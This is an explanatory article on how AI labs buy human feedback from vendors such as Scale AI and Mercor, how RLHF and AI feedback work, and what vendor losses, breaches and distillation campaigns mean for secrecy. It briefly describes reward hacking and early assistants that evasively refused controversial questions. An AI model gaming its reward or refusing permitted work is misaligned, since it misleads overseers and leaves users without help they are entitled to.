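# Does losing human data vendors push AI labs toward AI-generated feedback?

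## What do AI labs buy from human data vendors?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model that can only continue text. Its developer, an AI lab, first trains it to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. The model learns a great deal this way, but it answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the next phase of training, gives the example of a large Llama model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with state governors, gambling law and stray facts about the calendar. The next phase, post-training, turns such a model into one that answers the question and stops.

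Post-training depends partly on data that people produce for it. They write answers for the model to imitate, compare answers the model has given, and specify what a good answer must contain. Labs employ some of these people directly but buy much of the work from data vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage people to produce training data. People paid to compare, score or correct model answers are called raters, and their judgements are called human feedback.

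### What is for sale

The simplest product is the example answer. Someone writes a prompt that a user might type and the reply an ideal assistant would give, and the lab trains its model to produce similar replies.

A preference pair takes less writing, because the rater only marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some labs also ask how strongly the rater prefers it, on a five- or eight-point scale, though training often uses only which answer was preferred. Raters also correct faulty answers by rewriting them or explaining in words what is wrong.

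Vendors now also sell a lot of expert data, meaning tasks, model answers and scoring criteria from people with professional knowledge. The criteria are usually written as a rubric, a weighted list that a person or machine can use to score an answer to one task. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing a rubric to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

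The newest product is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at labs and start-ups for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, and they describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial terminal. In the Excel copy, a model might build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader would then compare it with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000.

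### Labs, vendors and contractors

Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as the go-betweens for skilled contractors. Handshake is another. Their product lines overlap. According to Barber and Denain, Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all used to sell mainly human-labelled data and have since added environments.

Mercor's history shows how fast the trade has changed. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and it switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. By November 2026 investors valued it at $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. But Mercor has elsewhere said that only about 30,000 professionals are active on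 its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza.

A lab first has to find a vendor with workers available. Lambert, who has helped to train openly published models, says this depends on who you know, and that vendors favour large budgets and famous customers. The lab and vendor sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases and priorities. Labs have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. The data arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, the lab uses the early batches largely for calibration and discards more of them than of later ones. It hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but this doesn't always happen. Some vendors have delivered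 what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Preference pairs work best when their answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies and faults. A lab therefore can't protect itself against losing a vendor by buying several years' worth of pairs in advance.

Contractors see very little of this. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor used software to interview her. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer, then joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers referred to the lab only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor soon announced that it was over. Her next assignment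 was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English.

Pay for this work varies widely. The job post that led Katya to Mercor's site promised $45 an hour and up, and some bankers, lawyers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The survey is small and comes from organisations that campaign on the workers' behalf, so its figures can't be taken as industry averages. "Human data" includes both a specialist's considered opinion and a hurried judgement by someone on low pay.

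A vendor may work for several competing labs, even though its contractors are bound by non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers of Mercor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as clients.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally starts with a model already trained on example answers to respond like an assistant, and it has three steps.

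First, the lab collects preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, includes an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which might have been the name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

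Comparisons are popular because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But the labels are still judgements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Sometimes both answers are wrong, and the label marks only the less bad one.

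In the second step the lab fits a reward model, a model that learns from the preference pairs to give any answer a score. The usual method assumes that each answer has a hidden quality, r, and that the gap between two qualities determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

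Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. A score has no meaning as an absolute grade because the prediction depends only on the gap. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

The lab fits the reward model by adjusting it until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A in the example above, the penalty is about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses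 with the features that raters tend to favour, whether or not anybody intended to reward those features.

The third step trains the language model itself. It produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Left unchecked, the language model may drift towards odd answers that exploit faults in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Labs commonly guard against this by subtracting a second term from the score:

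average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets its weight.

Even in ordinary RLHF, people don't score most of the answers the model learns from. Raters judge a sample, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores the rest.

### What a model can take over

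AI feedback is the same kind of judgement as human feedback, but a model produces it. The lab shows a judge model the prompt and two answers, perhaps with a rubric or a written set of principles, and records which answer the judge picks. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same whether a person or a model makes the choice. The theoretical text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ordinary annotators, experts, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as possible sources of preference labels. When a model supplies the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, and the lab can train the reward model and run the final training as before.

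Vendors sell at least three kinds of work: writing answers, judging them, and deciding what counts as good. Suppose a lab wants its model to summarise leases for tenants. Somebody has to write some summaries, somebody has to say which of two summaries is better, and somebody has to decide whether leaving out the clause on early termination is a serious failure or a reasonable way to keep the summary short. A judge model can apply that decision to a million summaries after somebody else has made it, so even a good judge model doesn't necessarily make the vendor unnecessary.

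Replacing human raters with a judge model does not replace the people who set the standard for judging. This is easy to miss with preference pairs, because raters do both jobs when the instructions do not cover a case. For example, a rater who picks the shorter of two summaries also helps decide how long summaries should be. A judge model in the same position relies on the tendencies it learned in training. The lab can accept those tendencies or pay someone to write a more complete standard.

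Models have taken over some kinds of this work faster than others. According to Lambert, stronger models now write most example answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference pairs, academic experiments find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading labs still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. In testing, judge models do much of the scoring, but the benchmarks and reference labels they rely on still require people.

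Automatic checks require no judgment from a person or a model. A lab can run a model's program against a set of tests, or use a few lines of code to compare its solution to an equation with the known answer or to check that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it can reduce the need for raters without any AI feedback. A drop in a lab's spending on raters is therefore not by itself evidence that a judge model has replaced them.

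Checks have limits even in programming. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but the tests don't show which ones make better engineering trade-offs. People also often have to write the tests or the reference answers. In the simulated workplaces, some graders are programs and others are judge models with a rubric, so a single purchase from a vendor can be used for both kinds of scoring.

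### The choice after a vendor goes

A lab that loses a vendor has three broad options. It can hire another vendor, which keeps people in the process but requires writing new instructions, calibrating new raters and perhaps waiting for specialists. It can bring the raters in-house. Barber and Denain heard from one founder of "substantially more in-housing" in environment building, and they list the vendor's margin and the secrecy of training plans among the reasons. But a vendor can usually put a large team on a project faster than a lab can recruit one. Finally, the lab can use a model for the part of the work that a model does well enough.

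Labs were already moving some of that work to models while their vendor relationships were intact, because models are cheaper and faster. A lab that lost a vendor and later used more AI feedback might therefore have made the same change anyway. Showing that the loss caused the change requires evidence that the lab would otherwise have kept paying people.

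## What happened when labs lost a vendor?

Since 2025, leading AI labs have twice lost a major data vendor at short notice. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, and several of Scale's other customers took steps to leave. In spring 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, and Meta suspended its work there. Both events seem to offer a test of whether losing vendors pushes labs toward AI-generated feedback, because they gave labs a reason, largely unrelated to price or better models, to stop buying human work. But labs keep their suppliers and training methods secret, so what they did next is only partly known.

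### Meta buys into Scale AI

Scale AI started in 2016 with large numbers of contractors to do routine labelling of text and images. It later recruited better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. By 2025 most of its revenue came from selling AI developers access to specialists, and a single annotation could cost up to $100, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Its revenue in 2024 was $870 million.

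On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's new "superintelligence" team but kept a seat on Scale's board. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that Scale intended to keep operating independently under an interim chief, Jason Droege.

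Many of Scale's largest customers compete with Meta. They had been sharing unreleased products and proprietary data with Scale's workers, and they feared that Meta would now learn their plans. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data.

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million there in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Five people told Reuters that Google now intended to stop working with Scale. It spoke to several of Scale's rivals in the week of the deal, and two sources said that the structure of labelling contracts would let it leave quickly. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was pulling back from Scale, and one source said that Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. Google and Microsoft declined to comment and xAI didn't respond, so the evidence for these plans comes from unnamed sources,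 and it doesn't establish that any of the three companies completely stopped using Scale.

Three of the sources said Google had already been trying to spread its work over more vendors for more than a year. Meta's deal seems to have turned that gradual diversification into a plan to leave Scale on every key contract.

### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI commented on its work with Scale twice within a week. On Friday 13 June, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that the company would keep working with Scale. "We don't just buy from Scale," Friar said, adding that acquisitions were bound to happen and that companies would slow innovation if they refused to work with each other.

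The following Wednesday OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. According to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI had decided over the previous six to twelve months that Scale couldn't provide enough expertise for the data it needed, and was already winding the work down before Meta invested. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

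These accounts don't fit together well. Friar's statement may have been accurate that day, since a company can keep using a vendor while it cuts its orders, but it gave no hint of an exit. The later account has some support. Before the spokesperson spoke, Reuters' sources had said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier, and Forbes had also reported a long wind-down. The later account was also convenient for OpenAI, which could avoid saying that it distrusted a supplier half owned by a competitor.

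If the spokesperson was right, OpenAI was changing suppliers because it wanted more skilled people, which makes it a poor example of a lab that lost a vendor. Friar had made a similar point in Paris, saying that smarter models create a need for "real expertise". One of Metz's sources said that OpenAI had come to rely more on newer vendors such as Mercor. None of this suggests that OpenAI dropped Scale because a judge model could do the job.

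### Where Scale's work went

Most of the evidence suggests that labs turned to rival vendors, although much of it comes from the rivals themselves. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". Manu Sharma, who runs Labelbox, expected customers leaving Scale to bring in "hundreds of millions" of dollars by the end of the year. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describing a "huge influx of demand".

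All three had something to sell, and an enquiry from a lab may not lead to a contract. Sharma's forecast deserves particular caution because even $200 million would have matched Google's entire planned spending with Scale that year, and Labelbox was competing for that money with at least four other vendors.

Mercor's sales figures are somewhat better evidence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September that its annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, had risen from $100 million in March to more than $450 million, and suggested that former Scale customers might explain part of the increase. But Mercor was already growing quickly, and investors had valued it at $2 billion in February, four months before the deal. The revenue figure is also uncertain, since Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*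 (2026) cites a source who put it above $1 billion that same September.

Some of the work may have gone in-house. Foody told Reuters that many labs now wanted to hire their own data labellers to keep their data secure. He didn't name any, and Mercor also sold software for recruiting and vetting such people. Even if labs did hire their own labellers, they would still be using human feedback.

None of these reports mentions a lab replacing Scale's raters with AI feedback. That isn't strong evidence that no lab did so, because the journalists were covering a corporate deal, many of their named sources ran vendors, and a lab that had started using a judge model for some comparisons would have had little reason to announce it. Google was talking to other vendors within days, which is more informative because it would make little sense if Google had a model ready to do the whole job.

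Scale survived, but its condition after the deal is unclear. Palazzolo reported in *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* that its investors were unsure at the time what the deal meant for its future. Reuters' sources expected it to keep its labelling work for the US government and for companies developing self-driving cars, but AI developers had been its biggest source of money. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* still listed Scale among Mercor's competitors in April 2026, and so did Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* that July. Neither article gives figures for Scale's labelling business after the deal.

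Meta itself kept buying from other vendors after paying $14.3 billion for a stake in one. Five months later, it was still using Mercor, one of that vendor's main competitors. In November 2025 Mercor ended a large Meta project and told thousands of contractors that their work on it was over, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

### The Mercor breach

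The attack on Mercor came through LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites the security firm Snyk as saying that developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. In March 2026 a hacking group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in two versions of the library.

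This is called a supply-chain attack. The hackers don't have to break into each victim's systems, because the victims install the harmful code themselves as part of software they trust. Here the code collected credentials, such as the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. It was active for roughly 40 minutes, according to AllMind AI's *After data breach, $10B valued startup Mercor is having a month*, a digest of press coverage. The library was so popular that even 40 minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies.

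Mercor confirmed the attack to its staff on 31 March. That week, someone using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, offered to sell what they said was Mercor's data. The offer included a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code, and three terabytes of video and other material. The published samples appeared to contain Slack and internal ticketing data, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

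It isn't clear who was selling. Nolan cites researchers who say TeamPCP may have begun working with Lapsus$. But many criminals borrow the Lapsus$ name, and Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told WIRED that nothing in the posts connected them to the original gang.

The more important question for the labs was whether the hackers had taken their material. According to unconfirmed reports, the hackers might have obtained customers' datasets and information about secret projects. Mercor later said the effect on customer and contractor data was "very limited". That finding came from an internal investigation and became public while the company was looking for new investment, so it isn't conclusive.

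### Meta leaves while OpenAI and Anthropic stay

By 3 April Meta had paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated. Two sources told WIRED that the pause was indefinite, and a Meta spokesman later confirmed that work had stopped. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. One of those projects, Chordus, taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. Its contractors heard only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope". Mercor tried to find other projects for the affected contractors.

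OpenAI continued its existing projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. It said the incident didn't affect its users' data. Anthropic also opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that both were still customers in July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also names Google as a customer.

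Anthropic had other reasons to worry about Mercor. In mid-April Forbes reported that Mercor's lead manager on the Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Mercor said it had recovered the money and that no customer had lost any. Some of Mercor's staff also believed that North Korean agents had used stolen credentials to pass its identity checks and do paid work there. Anthropic was still a customer three months later. It may have been satisfied with Mercor's fixes, or it may have had trouble finding the same workers elsewhere.

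The contractors had complaints of their own. AllMind AI counts five who filed lawsuits, and The Next Web describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. A press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre covers a class action in Northern California with claims that go well beyond the theft. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor:

- shared applicants' background checks and other vetting data with partners, in breach of federal regulations
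- monitored contractors' computers and gave the resulting data to clients
- used recorded job interviews to train AI models
- trained clients' models on material that other companies may own

Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative. The allegation about other companies' material could matter to labs even if their own secrets were safe, because some of that material might now be in their training data.

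There is no public sign that Meta has returned. Outlook Business described the suspension as indefinite in July, and Dina described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, also describes Meta as still absent in July, but it attributes this to a WIRED report from the first days of the pause, so it adds little evidence. When Foody announced a $750 million investment in November, he mentioned neither Meta nor the breach. Meta may have resumed work quietly, since both companies disclose little about their projects.

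### What replaced Mercor at Meta

No published account traces Meta's work after it left Mercor. Meta could have sent it to Scale, where it was by then the largest single investor, or to Surge AI or another vendor. *[It could also have hired its own raters, given some of the work to models, or simply dropped projects such as Chordus.]*

In the same month, April 2026, Meta began collecting detailed data on workplace activity to improve its AI systems. It later halted the programme after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). No evidence links the programme to Mercor. A record of how somebody works also contains no judgement of a model's answer, so it can't replace a preference pair without further work by a person or a model.

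In July Foody said Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure of four months earlier. Those four months cover nearly all of Meta's absence up to then. Documents obtained by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. If monthly revenue had been about $83 million until March and then risen steadily to $167 million in June, the half-year total would have been about $670 million, so the documents are at least roughly consistent with Foody's claim.

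Other labs seem to have more than made up for Meta. According to 茄子, about 91% of first-half revenue came from foundation-model developers, the companies that build large general-purpose models. Outlook Business attributes part of the growth to ordinary companies and application developers that train their own models, but everyone other than foundation-model developers accounted for only around $55 million, which is too little to explain most of the increase.

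Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, and Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. So the labs that kept using Mercor were not, as a group, abandoning human work there in the months after the breach. But we can't tell from Mercor's growth what Meta did. Meta could have moved its work to a judge model while other labs hired its former contractors.

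The Information's journalists saw a risk in Mercor's dependence on a few large customers, any of which might switch to a rival. 茄子 adds that labs might buy less from outside or build their own data operations. Mercor has also been preparing to sell labs something other than raters' time. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. A lab could therefore use raters less and still spend as much with Mercor.

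## Does AI feedback keep a lab's secrets better?

Google planned to leave Scale because a competitor had bought a stake in it, and Meta suspended work with Mercor after a security breach. Both had reason to worry about what outsiders had learned while working for them. A lab that uses a judge model to compare its answers doesn't have to show them to several hundred outside raters. How well this protects the lab's secrets depends mostly on who owns the judge and whose computers it runs on.

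### What outsiders see

Raters have to read a new model's answers to compare them, so they see what it can do before the public does. They also see the prompts, which reveal the skills the lab is trying to improve. Somebody who spends a month rating spreadsheet formulas can work out what the client wants, even without knowing who the client is. The grading guidelines reveal even more, because they set out which faults matter, how much each one matters and what to do in doubtful cases. The vendor has all of this for every project it runs, and some of those projects may be for competing labs.

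Some raters also read what users have typed. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist in California who reviewed real, anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT on Outlier, Scale's contractor platform. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on AI personalisation may see some.

### Project Lily

The most detailed account of this kind of work is Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, which draws on leaked documents and real prompts. In Project Lily, OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. The material could include whole conversations, though contractors didn't see usernames. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that a summary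 of the user's "memories" appeared above the prompt, and sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live.

The guidelines dealt mainly with tone. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers checked whether ChatGPT had answered the question and looked for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". Responses could mention finding information but couldn't imply that ChatGPT was a chef or knew how the user felt. Reviewers flagged only obvious factual mistakes, so other teams presumably checked accuracy. The job reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

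OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter, which it warns can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after the story was published. OpenAI's policy allows authorised staff and service providers to see users' content to improve its models, and users can opt out of having their chats used for this purpose. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have switched on the relevant setting.

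Removing usernames may not be enough to comply with EU data protection law. Constantin points to a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them. That case didn't concern a chatbot, and no court ruling is cited for Constantin's view of how it applies to Project Lily.

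A week later, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) drew on more internal documents and on interviews with contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. One document put the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects above ten thousand. Another barred reviewers from ever explaining why they suspected a contractor of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. That instruction is now public, and it got out without a hack. Contractors who secretly used AI created a further risk, since they may have pasted OpenAI's material into another company's chatbot.

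### Why guidelines can be worth more than labels

The Next Web argues that the Mercor breach alarmed labs because a competitor can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. A good technical reason to believe this is that preference pairs work best on the model they were collected for, so many pairs stolen from one lab would teach a rival's model little.

But the guidelines can be used on any model's answers. The rival could give them to its own raters, or put them in a judge model's prompt and label as many answers as it could afford. AI feedback has probably made stolen guidelines more valuable, because a thief no longer has to recruit hundreds of people to apply them.

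Some guidelines are worth more to a thief than others. A rule against emojis would reveal little, and Project Lily's instructions kept changing, so a copy would soon have been out of date. A detailed rubric for checking a company valuation would be much more valuable, since specialists may have spent weeks writing it. No public evidence shows that a lab has trained a model with guidelines taken from Mercor, so their value to a thief is still debatable.

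Knowledge can also move between labs without any theft. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk into American vendors' sales to Chinese labs. The six largest Chinese labs spend an estimated $500 million a year with these vendors, according to two entrepreneurs who said they got the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk reported that vendors may adapt or reuse training environments, and Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time in testing training methods. A vendor can do all this without handing over any customer's files, but its staff will still have learned what works from earlier projects.

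### A judge on the lab's own computers

If a lab runs its own judge model on its own computers, the prompt, answers and guidelines stay inside the company instead of going to a vendor whose contractors could show them to a journalist. OpenAI, for example, could have one of its models check ChatGPT's replies for condescension and emojis without anyone outside the company reading the conversations.

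A lab that switches to AI feedback could still lose secrets through its own employees or hackers. It already faced those risks when it used a vendor, so the switch is almost entirely a gain for secrecy.

Yet OpenAI, which has some of the strongest models in the world, was still showing real conversations to hundreds of contractors more than five months after the Mercor breach. It evidently thought the contractors' judgements were worth the risk of leaks.

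### A judge rented from a rival

A lab without a strong model might rent one through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to a model on another company's computers. Each request for a judgement would contain the prompt, the answers and usually the guidelines. If the other company is a competitor, the lab sends that competitor this material directly, whereas Scale's customers left because Meta might learn their plans through a vendor it partly owned.

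A competitor can learn a lot from how a lab uses its model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic was investigating what it regarded as abuse, and an ordinary business customer may have a contract that limits who can look at its data. But Scale's customers also had assurances about their data, and several of them still wanted to leave.

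The rival's terms may also forbid the arrangement. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A model's verdict that one answer is better than another is also output, so a lab that trains on such verdicts could break the terms even if it copies none of the model's text.

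The lab also might not be able to trust the verdicts. In September 2026 three US security agencies advised American AI companies to "subtly alter" their models' responses to suspected offenders. If a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time and its owner secretly reverses one verdict in ten at random, its accuracy falls to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The lab would be training on deliberate errors that look much like ordinary ones. The owner could also close the account, and a lab that had turned to AI feedback after losing a vendor would then have lost a second supplier.

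### Distillation through feedback

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. In the best-known form, the stronger model writes answers and the weaker one learns to imitate them. Labs often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Feedback can have a similar effect less directly. When a stronger model judges a weaker model's answers for RLAIF, the weaker model picks up the stronger one's preferences, even though it is never trained on the stronger one's writing. Ordinary RLHF does the same with the preferences of human raters, but a lab pays raters to provide them, whereas a competitor may have expressly refused to let its model be used this way.

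Verdicts pass much less information from one model to the other than written answers do. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a score with ten possible values carries at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). A written answer of several hundred words can carry far more. If the weaker model never produces a correct proof, verdicts alone won't teach it how to write one. They are more useful for teaching a model which of its existing behaviors to repeat more often.

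In the clearest reported case, Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude grading tasks with rubrics, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". DeepSeek's campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, but these also covered reasoning and rewriting politically sensitive answers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many involved grading. The whole campaign made up only about 1% of the three labs' exchanges, so grading was a small part of what Anthropic found.

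According to Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in June 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They say the capabilities that Moonshot and MiniMax took include reinforcement learning. That could mean using an American model as a judge, but it could also mean having one write practice tasks.

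The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale here, the disguised accounts and the breach of the companies' terms. Johnson points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their training data.

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in making the accusation. For the Reuters investigation, journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output for training in increasingly sophisticated ways. This independent evidence makes the general accusation more believable, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures.

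### Which labs gain

Secrecy pushes labs towards AI feedback most when they already have a strong model, as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do. These labs can keep the whole process in-house, and no competitor's terms apply.

Other labs can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. If a lab runs the model itself, the developer sees none of the lab's prompts or answers. The lab still has to check the licence, which may set its own conditions, and the best model it can download may be a worse judge than the best one it could rent.

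If no open-weight model is good enough for the task, the lab may keep its secrets better with a human vendor than with an AI judge rented from another company. The vendor's contractors may leak information, but the vendor doesn't usually build a competing chatbot.

### What can still leak

Even a lab with its own judge model needs software to send it requests, and the Mercor breach began in software of this kind, the LiteLLM library. The Next Web reports that LiteLLM is present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments, and that one of the two malicious versions ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. A lab that had replaced every rater with a judge model would have been just as exposed if it had installed either version.

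*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models while concealing their origin, and central systems that spread traffic across several providers. Labs that hide behind a transfer station take on another risk, because whoever runs it may be able to read the prompts and guidelines they send through it.

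Many labs that use judge models still pay outside experts to write the rubrics. Far fewer outsiders have access to a project when models do the judging, but the remaining ones know the rubrics, which are probably the part a competitor would most like to have.

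## How does a model give feedback in place of a person?

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, so a lab that wants a judgement has to extract it from those probabilities. Anthropic published the first well-known method for this in December 2022 and used it only for judgements about harm.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic was then training its assistants with RLHF on two kinds of preference pair, one about helpfulness and one about harm. The resulting assistants were often evasive because raters had rewarded them for dodging harmful requests. They tended to refuse controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. To fix this with human feedback, Anthropic would have needed new instructions for raters and many new labels.

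In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels about harm with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with almost any request. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

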